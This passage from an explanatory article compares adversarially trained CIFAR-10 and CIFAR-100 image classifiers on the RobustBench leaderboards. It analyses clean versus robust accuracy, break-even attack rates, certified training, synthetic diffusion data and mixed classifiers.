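An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the RobustBench team tests independently. Researchers who don't supply the network can temporarily enter their own AutoAttack result, which the team marks as unverified and may later remove.

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard had 99 entries, including the undefended network, and the newest came from 2024 papers. In May, the list of downloadable networks in the RobustBench software had the same leader and nothing newer. The top entry is therefore the best network that RobustBench has tested, but the leaderboard could be missing a better one from 2025 or 2026.

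### What the columns mean

Each row gives a rank, the paper's title, the clean accuracy, two robust accuracies, two flags, the architecture and the venue. Notes under the title give details such as the use of synthetic training images, the rounded budget of 0.031 or a compressed network.

The first robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack. The second, the best known robust accuracy, determines the rank. It is lower than the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 99 entries. For 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 points and comes from an additional attack, MultiTargeted, that the original researchers ran. For the other five, the difference ranges from 0.37 to 11.10 points.

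The choice between the two figures changes the order at the top. Ranking by AutoAttack would put the MeanSparse version of the leading model first and move the stable neural ODE from 16th place to fifth. The order would also change on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench gives a MeanSparse network 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under an adaptive attack. The lower figure places it just behind the network it modifies, which has 42.66%.

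One flag marks an AutoAttack result as possibly unreliable. AutoAttack raises it when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the flag after Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All by more than 10 points.

Only k-Winners-Take-All and the stable neural ODE have this flag. For 32 other entries, including the 2017 Madry model and TRADES, the column says "unknown". The robust accuracy of an entry without the flag can still be unreliable. AutoAttack overstated the robust accuracies of the two MeanSparse networks by 2.18 and 3.14 points, and neither network is flagged.

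The other flag marks extra training data, which Croce and colleagues say gives a clear advantage in both accuracies. It covers additional photographs but generally not synthetic images, usually because the image generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The leading model is therefore listed as using no extra data, and its 300 million synthetic images are mentioned only in a note. The best network trained without additional photographs or synthetic images ranks 38th, with 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy.

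Clean accuracy does not affect the ranking, even when robust accuracy is tied. The networks in 47th and 48th place both have 57.14% robust accuracy, but the 47th has 85.29% clean accuracy and the 48th has 88.98%. Bunzel also points out that RobustBench concentrates on defended models and lacks a proper set of undefended ones for comparison.

### Two networks 31 images apart

The networks in 17th and 18th place have almost the same robust accuracy but very different natural errors. The 17th comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), and the 18th from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023).

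| | Rebuffi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 17 | 18 |
| Network | WideResNet-70-16 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Synthetic images | 1 million | 10 million |
| Clean | 88.54% | 93.69% |
| Robust | 64.20% | 63.89% |
| Natural error | 11.46% | 6.31% |
| Boundary error | 24.34% | 29.80% |

The higher-ranked network labels 31 more images correctly under attack. The lower-ranked one labels 515 more correctly when nobody attacks.

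Rebuffi and colleagues combined synthetic images with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. The best earlier network of the same architecture trained without outside photographs had 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% robust accuracy. Their network's robust accuracy was 7.06 points higher, with 3.25 points from lower natural error and 3.81 from lower boundary error.

Xu and colleagues measured how a single step of Madry training moves the decision boundary in two partly trained ResNet-18s. In both networks, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the images whose margin, or distance from the boundary, was already below 8/255. This made those images easier to attack, even though they were in the batch used for that step.

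Their method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), minimises:

average of L(x, y) over all images + (λ/n) · sum of h(R(x)) over correctly classified images

Here n is the number of images in the batch, R(x) is an approximate margin that is never larger than the true one, and h is a penalty that decreases as the margin grows. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the penalty reaches zero at a margin of 16/255, so images far from the boundary don't affect the second term. A larger λ puts more weight on robustness.

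The two terms correspond closely to the two parts of robust error, natural error and boundary error, in that order. The second term corresponds to boundary error because it includes only images the network already classifies correctly, whereas the stability term of TRADES also includes misclassified images.

Without synthetic images, the same architecture trained with DyART had 85.55% clean and 54.69% robust accuracy. Adding 10 million synthetic images raised robust accuracy by 9.20 points, of which 8.14 came from lower natural error and only about one from lower boundary error. Robust accuracy alone does not show that the network improved mostly at classifying unperturbed images and only slightly at resisting attacks.

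The pair doesn't show which training method is better, because the networks and the data differ. A WideResNet-70-16 has roughly seven times as many parameters as a WideResNet-28-10. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images, and it reached 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. The DyART network scores higher on both, but it was trained with ten times as many synthetic images.

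### When the two swap places

A user choosing between the finished networks doesn't need to know which method is better. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the expected errors are:

- Xu and colleagues: 6.31% + q × 29.80%
- Rebuffi and colleagues: 11.46% + q × 24.34%

The two networks make the same number of mistakes when 5.15 = 5.46 × q, so q is 94.3%. If attackers alter a smaller share of the images than that, the lower-ranked network makes fewer mistakes. For example, if they alter 1,000 images out of 10,000, the lower-ranked network makes about 929 mistakes and the higher-ranked one about 1,389.

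There is a shortcut for any pair in which each network is ahead on one accuracy:

break-even q = clean lead / (clean lead + robust lead)

For this pair, the shortcut gives 5.15 / (5.15 + 0.31), which is again 94.3%. It works because the difference in boundary error is the sum of the two leads.

So far every mistake counts the same. If a mistake on an attacked image does k times as much harm as one on an ordinary image, the condition becomes:

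q / (1 − q) = clean lead / (k × robust lead)

The break-even share falls to 62.4% with k = 10 and to 14.2% with k = 100. A user who fears attacks far more than ordinary mistakes could therefore reasonably choose the higher-ranked network even if attacks are fairly uncommon. That network is also a reasonable choice when almost all the images a classifier receives have been attacked, perhaps because an earlier filter passes on only suspicious ones. For most other uses, the smaller network, which makes fewer natural errors, is the better choice.

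The 94.3% is imprecise because it depends on a lead of only 31 images in robust accuracy. If that lead is due to chance, the lower-ranked network may be better at every attack rate. The 94.3% could also be too high, because the two networks were not tested equally. Rebuffi and colleagues ran an additional attack on their network, which broke five more images than AutoAttack had, while the DyART network's robust accuracy comes from AutoAttack alone. If a stronger attack broke another 100 of the DyART network's images, the break-even share would fall to 79.7%.

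### A network with a proof

Both of those robust accuracies are upper limits. The small network in 92nd place also has a lower limit, its certified accuracy of 32.24%. It comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, who built on a technique called interval bound propagation. The technique follows every allowed change through the network at once:

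1. Replace each pixel value with an interval, from 8/255 below it to 8/255 above it.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, calculate the smallest and largest values that these intervals allow. The middle of the new interval is the usual weighted sum of the old middles. Its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight without the sign.
3. Apply the activation function to both ends of the interval.
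4. Repeat up to the last layer, which gives the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class.

If all these leads are positive, no allowed change can alter the label. If one is negative, the image may still be robust, because the intervals are usually too wide. Suppose two neurons are always equal, with values between 0.8 and 1.2. Their difference is always zero, but the calculation treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. This extra width can build up from layer to layer.

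Interval bound training minimises the loss at the worst point the intervals allow. This overestimates the worst loss, whereas PGD training underestimates it because the attack may miss it. The network has to learn weights that keep the intervals narrow, which makes it harder for the network to classify images accurately. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) observed that most neurons die during interval training, meaning they stop responding to the image, and suggested that this could limit what the network can represent.

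The intervals are especially loose early in training, which can make it unstable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore mix in a tighter bound at the start and, at a budget of 8/255, phase it out again. Like TRADES, their loss can also include a term for unmodified images. They trained the same architecture with three schedules for the weight on that term:

| Weight on unmodified images | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | Certified |
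|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |
| Falls from 1 to 0 | 44.73% | 34.29% | 32.24% |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 | 54.53% | 34.26% | 30.45% |

The leaderboard network's figures match the middle row. The first version is better than the middle one in all three columns. The third has 9.80 points more clean accuracy than the middle one and 1.79 points less certified accuracy, so by the shortcut above its guaranteed error is lower unless attackers alter more than 84.6% of the images. Under PGD, the accuracy of the last two versions differs by three images in 10,000.

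AutoAttack and the proof leave only 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided for the leaderboard network.

Bilateral Adversarial Training ranks one place below the certified network, with 92.80% clean and 29.35% robust accuracy. The certified network is ahead because it labels 329 more images correctly under attack, although it labels 4,807 fewer correctly without an attack. It has the lower expected error only if attackers alter more than 93.6% of the images. However, it also has a guarantee that no future attack within the budget can take its robust accuracy below 32.24%, which neither its rank nor its AutoAttack accuracy reflects.

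### Five ways to combine the accuracies

The certified network's robust-to-clean ratio is 73.0%, slightly higher than the 72.8% of the WideResNet-28-10 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The WideResNet's clean and robust accuracies are both more than twice the certified network's. If only images with a proof of robustness count as robust, the certified network's ratio is 72.1%, below the WideResNet's.

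The table compares five scores on these networks, the near-tied pair and two extreme cases. The gap is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the boundary error. The last column shows the expected error if attackers alter 10% of the images. Lower is better for the gap and the expected error, and higher is better for the others.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | Robust | Gap | Ratio | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Error at q = 10% |
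|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Diffusion Models | 92.44% | 67.31% | 25.13 | 72.8% | 79.88 | 77.90 | 10.07% |
| Xu and colleagues | 93.69% | 63.89% | 29.80 | 68.2% | 78.79 | 75.97 | 9.29% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 88.54% | 64.20% | 24.34 | 72.5% | 76.37 | 74.43 | 13.89% |
| Certified network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 12.09 | 73.0% | 38.69 | 37.74 | 56.48% |
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 | 0% | 47.39 | 0 | 14.70% |
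| Same answer every time | 10% | 10% | 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 90.00% |

The gap and the ratio both put the constant classifier first and the certified network second. As with the attack success rate, a network can improve either score by making more natural errors, so neither is suitable for ranking. The ratio is still useful for comparing networks with similar clean accuracy.

The arithmetic mean doesn't have this fault. It equals 100% minus the expected error when attackers alter half the images, so ranking by the mean amounts to assuming that q, the share of images attacked, is 50%. Ranking by robust accuracy amounts to assuming that q is 100%, and ranking by clean accuracy amounts to assuming that it is zero. The undefended network has a higher mean than the certified network because it would make fewer mistakes at an attack rate of 50%.

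The harmonic mean is 2 × clean × robust / (clean + robust), which is low if either accuracy is low. An undefended network with no robust accuracy scores zero, however accurate it is on ordinary images. It therefore ranks below a classifier that labels every image "cat", which is still correct on cat images under attack.

The harmonic mean also implies an attack rate, but a different one for each network. A small gain in robust accuracy raises the score by (clean/robust)² times as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy. Expected error weighs the two gains in the same proportion when:

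q = clean² / (clean² + robust²)

The implied rate is 68% for the network of Xu and colleagues. It is higher for networks with a lower ratio, so it tends to be higher on CIFAR-100, although nothing about that dataset makes attacks more likely.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports both means and calls the harmonic mean the "Natural-Robustness Ratio", although it is not the ratio of the two accuracies. The paper's training method, RAAT, uses weaker perturbations for training images near the decision boundary and adds a term that makes predictions vary more smoothly between altered versions of an image. In a comparison with 11 other methods on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18, a version of RAAT ranked first on both means.

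The ranking below first place depends on the score. KD+SWA, with 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy, is second by the arithmetic mean and fourth by the harmonic mean. RPAT, with 82.27% and 50.75%, is fourth by the arithmetic mean and second by the harmonic mean. The two methods break even at an attack rate of 65.8%. The scores disagree because the arithmetic mean corresponds to a lower attack rate and the harmonic mean to a higher one.

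Which method ranks first can depend on whether the arithmetic or harmonic mean is used. In a separate CIFAR-100 comparison of nine methods, Wang, Ye and colleagues give only the arithmetic mean. The basic version of RAAT ranks first with 42.09, from 58.53% clean and 25.65% robust accuracy. By harmonic mean it would rank third with 35.67, behind ADR with 36.01 and TE with 35.88. They point out that most of the competing methods use additional training techniques that basic RAAT lacks, so the comparison may understate what RAAT adds. When RAAT includes those techniques, it leads by both means on CIFAR-100 as well, on the PreActResNet-18.

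Expected error makes the assumed attack rate explicit, so a reader who thinks 10% is wrong can substitute another rate, which is harder to do with a harmonic mean. Calculating expected error requires only the two accuracies, so readers can do it for any paper that reports both.

### Comparing without a score

Ranking some pairs of networks requires no assumption about the attack rate. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. Its expected error is then at least as low at every attack rate. The Better Diffusion Models network dominates the one from Rebuffi and colleagues, with 3.90 points more clean accuracy and 3.11 points more robust accuracy. The Better Diffusion Models network doesn't dominate the DyART network, which has 1.25 points more clean accuracy and is the better choice if attackers alter fewer than 26.8% of the images.

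The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. Only three of the 99 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard are on it. One is the leading model, and the other two each combine a robust network with a more accurate one.

Leaving out those two combinations gives a front of four single networks:

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
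| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 64.20% |
| Leading model | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A network can be on the front without being a sensible choice. The Jacobian network is there because it labels 11 more unmodified images correctly than the leading model, but it has almost no robustness. The undefended network is the best choice at attack rates below about 1.5%, and the leading model is the best choice above that. The other two networks on the front are not the best choice at any attack rate.

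Dominance also ignores sampling error. The leading model has 9.82 points more robust accuracy than the DyART network, but does not dominate it because it labels one fewer of the 10,000 unmodified images correctly, a difference too small to base a decision on. The break-even calculation handles this case better because it shows that the DyART network is ahead only if attackers alter less than about 0.1% of the images.

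Fronts are most informative when the networks on them had similar resources. Among networks trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, with at least 50% robust accuracy, two are undominated. One has 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy, and the other has 88.71% and 57.81%. The first ranks two places higher, but the second, which is narrower, has the lower expected error unless attackers alter more than about 90% of the images.

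Fronts are also useful for comparing training methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same architecture with 33 different schedules for the weight on unmodified images, using both their method and plain interval bound training. At a certified accuracy of 30%, their method raised clean accuracy from roughly 45% to 55%.

A Pareto front applies to only one attack budget. Xu and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10s with DyART and TRADES, without synthetic images, and ran AutoAttack on them at several budgets. Clean accuracy was 85.55% for DyART and 82.92% for TRADES. At 8/255, DyART also had the higher robust accuracy, 54.69% against 54.28%, so it dominated TRADES. At 16/255, TRADES had the higher robust accuracy, 21.59% against 20.79%, and would be the better choice if attackers altered more than about 77% of the images.

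## One training method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The leading CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% robust accuracy and the leading CIFAR-100 network has 42.66%, but the two networks also differ in size and training. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison possible in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by training the same architecture, a WideResNet-70-16, on each dataset with the same method and 50 million synthetic images.

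| Dataset | Clean | Robust | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust-to-clean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 6.75% | 22.56% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 24.78% | 32.55% | 56.7% |

These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, another attack, MALT, made the model misclassify one more image, so RobustBench gives 42.66% as the best known figure. Robust accuracy is 28.02 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Higher natural error accounts for 18.03 of those points, and higher boundary error accounts for the other 9.99.

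### How the method works

The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Wang and colleagues used a 2022 design called EDM (elucidating diffusion model). The procedure is:

1. Train the diffusion model on the dataset's own training images, without any outside photographs.
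2. Generate images one class at a time, so that each comes with a label. Fifty million images make 5 million per class on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 per class on CIFAR-100.
3. Fill each training batch with one real image for every four synthetic ones.
4. Attack the images with 10 steps of PGD and update the classifier using the TRADES loss with a weight of 5.
5. After each epoch, measure robust accuracy on 1,024 training images kept aside for this purpose. Keep the version of the classifier with the highest score.

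An epoch is always 50,000 images, regardless of the size of the synthetic set. Over 2,000 epochs, training uses each real image about 400 times and each synthetic image once or twice. Each epoch takes just under ten minutes on eight A100 processors, so training takes about two weeks.

For smaller experiments with one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

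### Why synthetic images help

Without synthetic images, adversarial training overfits badly. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Its robust accuracy on the test images peaked after about 90 epochs and then fell by nine points. By the end, robust accuracy was almost 60 points higher on the training images.

| Synthetic images | Robust, best version | Robust, end of training | Clean, end of training |
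|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 82.59% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 87.47% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 90.58% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 90.89% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 91.15% |

The overfitting disappears at 500,000 images, and more images add little unless training is also longer or the network larger. In separate runs, adding 20 million images raised robust accuracy by 9.12 points after 400 epochs, and three quarters of that gain came from lower natural error. Extending training to 2,400 epochs added another 3.62 points, mostly from lower boundary error.

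Image quality matters too, but mainly when it is very poor. Wang and colleagues measured it by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and varied it by changing the number of denoising steps. All these runs used a million images:

| Images | FID (lower is better) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| By class, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| By class, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
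| By class, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Without classes, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

For the last row, the diffusion model generated images without a specified class, and an ordinary classifier labelled them afterwards. These images have a better FID than the 10-step images in the second row, but the network trained on them has lower natural and robust accuracy. Errors in the classifier's labels could explain this, and would mainly increase natural error.

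Even the 5-step images raise robust accuracy by 3.4 points compared with using no synthetic images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) found that even images of random noise can help. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic data works. They suggest it may matter more that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones.

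### Where the gains came from on each dataset

Gowal and colleagues used 100 million images from an older diffusion model, DDPM, to reach 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.49% on CIFAR-100. Rebuffi and colleagues used a million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues later kept most of this training setup but replaced the images, which improved FID from 3.28 to 1.82 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.58 to 2.09 on CIFAR-100.

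All the networks below are WideResNet-70-16s. The first is from 2020 and used no synthetic images.

| Synthetic images | CIFAR-10 robust | Natural error | Boundary error | CIFAR-100 robust | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | 14.71% | 28.15% | 30.03% | 39.14% | 30.83% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 64.20% | 11.46% | 24.34% | 34.64% | 36.44% | 28.92% |
| 1 million, EDM | 65.54% | 8.02% | 26.44% | 38.69% | 29.79% | 31.52% |
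| 50 million, EDM | 70.69% | 6.75% | 22.56% | 42.67% | 24.78% | 32.55% |

Robust accuracy rises by about 13 points on both datasets from the first row to the last. On CIFAR-10, 7.96 points of the gain come from lower natural error and 5.59 from lower boundary error. On CIFAR-100, natural error falls by 14.36 points and boundary error rises by 1.72, so the whole gain comes from images that the earlier network misclassified without an attack.

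The CIFAR-100 networks still became better at resisting attacks, as the share of correctly classified images that survive an attack rose from 49.3% to 56.7%. The newly correct images are probably the harder ones, which tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so many of them moved from natural error to boundary error.

### What the split between the errors means

Wang and colleagues trained four pairs of networks with the same settings on both datasets. The table shows how much lower robust accuracy is on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and how much of the difference comes from each type of error.

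| Network | Synthetic images | Difference in robust accuracy | From natural error | From boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 27.70 | 23.06 | 4.64 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 28.34 | 19.69 | 8.65 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 26.85 | 21.77 | 5.08 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 28.02 | 18.03 | 9.99 |

The total hardly changes, but natural error makes up anywhere from 64% to 83% of it. The split therefore depends on the training as well as on the datasets.

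Comparing boundary errors also understates how much less the CIFAR-100 network resists attacks than the CIFAR-10 network, because the CIFAR-100 network has fewer correctly classified images to lose. If it still classified 75.8% of those images correctly under attack, as the CIFAR-10 network does, its robust accuracy would be 57.02%. That would close 14.35 points of the 28.02-point gap in robust accuracy without any change in natural error. By this calculation, weaker resistance to attack accounts for about half of the gap, rather than the third that boundary error suggests.

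The two errors don't have separate causes either, because adversarial training itself raises natural error. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 96.15% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.47% on CIFAR-100 according to Wang and colleagues, and Bunzel gives similar figures. The defended version with 50 million images has 92.27% and 72.58%. Its 28.34-point difference in robust accuracy therefore has three parts:

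- 15.68 points of natural error that are there without a defence;
- 4.01 points because the defence costs more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (7.89 points, against 3.88 on CIFAR-10);
- 8.65 points of boundary error.

The undefended networks had no synthetic images, so the defence may cost more than this on both datasets.

As in the earlier sweeps, a higher TRADES weight increases natural error and reduces boundary error. On CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images, raising the weight from 2 to 8 increased natural error by 2.21 points and reduced boundary error by 3.08 points.

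### Fewer images per class

Even undefended networks make about five times as many natural errors on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class. Synthetic images can only partly make up for this, because the diffusion model that generates them is trained on the same 500 images per class.

The results above fit this explanation. Going from one million to 50 million synthetic images, with longer training, lowered the WideResNet-70-16's natural error by 5.01 points on CIFAR-100 but only 1.27 points on CIFAR-10. However, CIFAR-10 also had much less natural error to remove, which could explain its smaller drop. A direct test would be to train on CIFAR-10 with only 500 real images per class.

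### Confusion between similar classes

The hundred classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 official groups of five, such as trees or fish. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) uses these groups to separate mistakes within a group, such as calling an oak a maple, from mistakes across groups, such as calling a fish a truck. The table shows the paper's results for a ResNet-50 trained with TRADES and attacked with 200-step PGD at 8/255.

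| What counts as correct | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact class | Any wrong class | 57.12% | 26.52% |
| Any class in the right group | Any wrong class | 67.67% | 41.27% |
| Any class in the right group | A class in another group | 67.67% | 28.80% |

Counting any class in the right group as correct lowers natural error from 42.88% to 32.33%, so about a quarter of this network's natural errors are confusions within a group. Ma and colleagues give that share as 35%, which doesn't match the accuracies they report. Both figures are far above the 4% that random mistakes would produce, so similarity between classes clearly matters, but most mistakes are still between groups.

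The groups seem to help much more under attack, raising robust accuracy by almost 15 points in the second row, but that attack is designed only to produce a wrong class, which can be in the same group. For the third row, Ma and colleagues targeted each of the 95 classes in other groups in turn, and the improvement fell to 2.28 points. That is within the margin of error, since they ran this attack on only 1,000 images. This attack is also more thorough than the one in the first row, so an equally thorough attack on the exact classes would probably widen the difference.

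Attacks across groups are harder on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) tested a robust ResNet-18 with attacks that each targeted one class, and those meant to make it classify vehicles as animals almost never succeeded. On CIFAR-100, the attacker has 19 other groups to choose from, and some similar objects, such as buses and streetcars, are in different groups.

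When a network can prove that an image is robust, the labels it still confuses mostly belong to the same group. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) trained a CIFAR-100 network to guarantee a short list of possible labels instead of a single one. For 78% of the images with such a guarantee, every label on the list came from the same group. Images with a guarantee are probably easier than average.

Ma and colleagues' networks are old and much less accurate than the one from Wang and colleagues, so the proportions could be different today.

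### Wrong and ambiguous test labels

Some natural errors occur because the test label is wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) trained a classifier and flagged test images where its predictions suggested that the given label was wrong. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged image, and it counted as a label error if fewer than three agreed with the given label.

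| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images | 275 | 2,235 |
| Label errors | 54 (0.54%) | 585 (5.85%) |
| – majority chose the suggested label instead | 18 | 318 |
| – majority saw both labels | 0 | 20 |
| – majority saw neither label | 4 | 37 |
| – no majority | 32 | 210 |

These counts are lower limits, because nobody checked the images that the classifier didn't flag. The last category may include images that are too blurred at 32 by 32 pixels for people to agree on what they show.

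A classifier that always gave the true label would be marked wrong on at least the images where a majority rejected the given label. That limits its accuracy to 99.78% on CIFAR-10 and 96.45% on CIFAR-100. If it were also marked wrong on all the disputed images, the limits would be 99.46% and 94.15%. The same limits apply to robust accuracy.

Real networks can exceed these ceilings by reproducing the wrong labels. The best undefended CIFAR-100 network in Bunzel's collection has 96.08% accuracy, or 392 errors, so its predictions must match the given labels on at least 193 of the 585 faulty images. Some of these matches may be reasonable answers to ambiguous images. Others may come from similar mistakes in the training labels, since Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more often than small ones.

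The identified label errors can explain at most 5.85 of the 18.03 points of extra natural error on CIFAR-100. They explain that much only if the CIFAR-100 network's predictions differ from the given labels on all 585 CIFAR-100 images with identified label errors, and the CIFAR-10 network's predictions match the given labels on all 54 such images in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 2,478 unmodified images, so at least 1,893 of those images have no identified label error.

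### Which comparisons across the datasets are sound

The paired networks from Wang and colleagues are a fair test of how much harder CIFAR-100 is for one training method. They use the same architecture, attack budget, training length and test-set size. But Wang and colleagues tuned settings such as the TRADES weight on CIFAR-10 and reused them on CIFAR-100, so better settings for CIFAR-100 might narrow the gap.

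AutoAttack could also be slightly weaker on CIFAR-100, where its targeted attacks try only nine of the 99 wrong classes. MALT chooses its target classes differently and found just one more vulnerable image than AutoAttack, so this probably matters little for the leading network.

Robust accuracies on different datasets can't show which of two defences is better. A network with 43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 may use the same defence as one with 71% on CIFAR-10. Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report beating the previous best networks trained without outside data by 4.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.03 on CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 networks had much more natural error to remove. It is safer to compare two methods on each dataset and see whether the same one does better on both.

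### CIFAR-100 results from 2025 and 2026

The network from Wang and colleagues still led RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard in April 2026, when the newest entries were from 2024.

Huang and colleagues extended the method by using the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. During training, an additional loss term pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the same image. The diffusion model isn't needed afterwards, so it adds no cost when the classifier is in use. Their CIFAR-100 networks used a million synthetic images:

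| Network | Added features | Clean | Robust | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 68.34% | 35.72% | 31.66% | 32.62% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 69.85% | 36.27% | 30.15% | 33.58% |
| ViT-B/2 | No | 68.53% | 36.52% | 31.47% | 32.01% |
| ViT-B/2 | Yes | 69.95% | 37.43% | 30.05% | 32.52% |

Both networks gain robust accuracy only because natural error falls, as with the earlier improvements on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with a million images and reached 70.21% clean and 38.69% robust accuracy. Neither network matches those figures, though the WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than the WideResNet-28-10.

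On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 transformer with 50 million images and reached 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy. Both are higher than for the WideResNet-70-16 from Wang and colleagues. Training a ViT-B/2 for CIFAR-100 with 50 million images would show whether it also outperforms the WideResNet there.

Other recent work uses small networks without synthetic images. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends a network's parameters from successive epochs to reduce overfitting. It reports 26.09% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 1.96 points above the best of the four methods it compares against. Basic RAAT, from Wang, Ye and colleagues, has 25.65%. A 2022 ResNet-18 listed on RobustBench, also trained without synthetic images, has higher robust accuracy than both, at 27.67%. Its clean accuracy is 65.45%, which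 is 6.92 points above basic RAAT's.

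## Mixed classifiers that recover clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 Pareto front includes two classifiers from the same research group that each combine a robust network with a more accurate one. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) averages the output probabilities of an undefended network and a robust one, with a third network setting the weights. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the third network with a fixed formula. On CIFAR-100, the mixtures in both papers have 8 to 11 points more clean accuracy than the robust networks inside them, and about 1 to 4 points less robust accuracy.

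### When the robust network's answer survives

For an image x, write a(x) for the accurate network's probabilities and r(x) for the robust network's. The mixture's probabilities are:

m(x) = (1 − α) · a(x) + α · r(x)

The robust network's weight α is between 1/2 and 1. The mixture predicts the class with the highest mixed probability.

The accurate network has no robustness, so the worst case is that an attacker moves all its probability onto one wrong class. That adds 1 − α to the wrong class and nothing to the right one. The robust network's margin is the probability of its top class minus that of the runner-up, and in the mixture it gives the top class a lead of at least α × margin over every other class. The mixture therefore keeps the robust network's answer if that answer stays the same under every allowed change, always with:

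margin ≥ (1 − α) / α

At α = 0.9 the robust network needs a margin of 0.11, and at α = 0.6 it needs 0.67. At α = 0.5 it would need 100% confidence, and below that no margin is enough. When Bai and colleagues mixed two ResNet-18s, robust accuracy climbed quickly from near zero to more than 30% around α = 0.5. Averaging the networks' raw scores would give no such guarantee, because raw scores have no upper limit and an attacked network's scores could outweigh any margin.

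The mixture gains clean accuracy because robust networks tend to be unsure when they are wrong. The table shows the average margins of the two ResNet-18s:

| Network | Images | Margin when right | Margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Clean | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Undefended | Attacked (PGD) | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust | Clean | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust | Attacked (AutoAttack) | 0.774 | 0.553 |

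The robust network's margin is larger on attacked images it gets right (0.774) than on clean images it gets wrong (0.434). The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. A threshold between them lets the accurate network's answers correct many of the clean mistakes while keeping most of the robust network's correct answers on attacked images. The undefended network is most confident when an attack has succeeded against it, so its margin doesn't help decide which network to trust.

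### A hard image and an easy one

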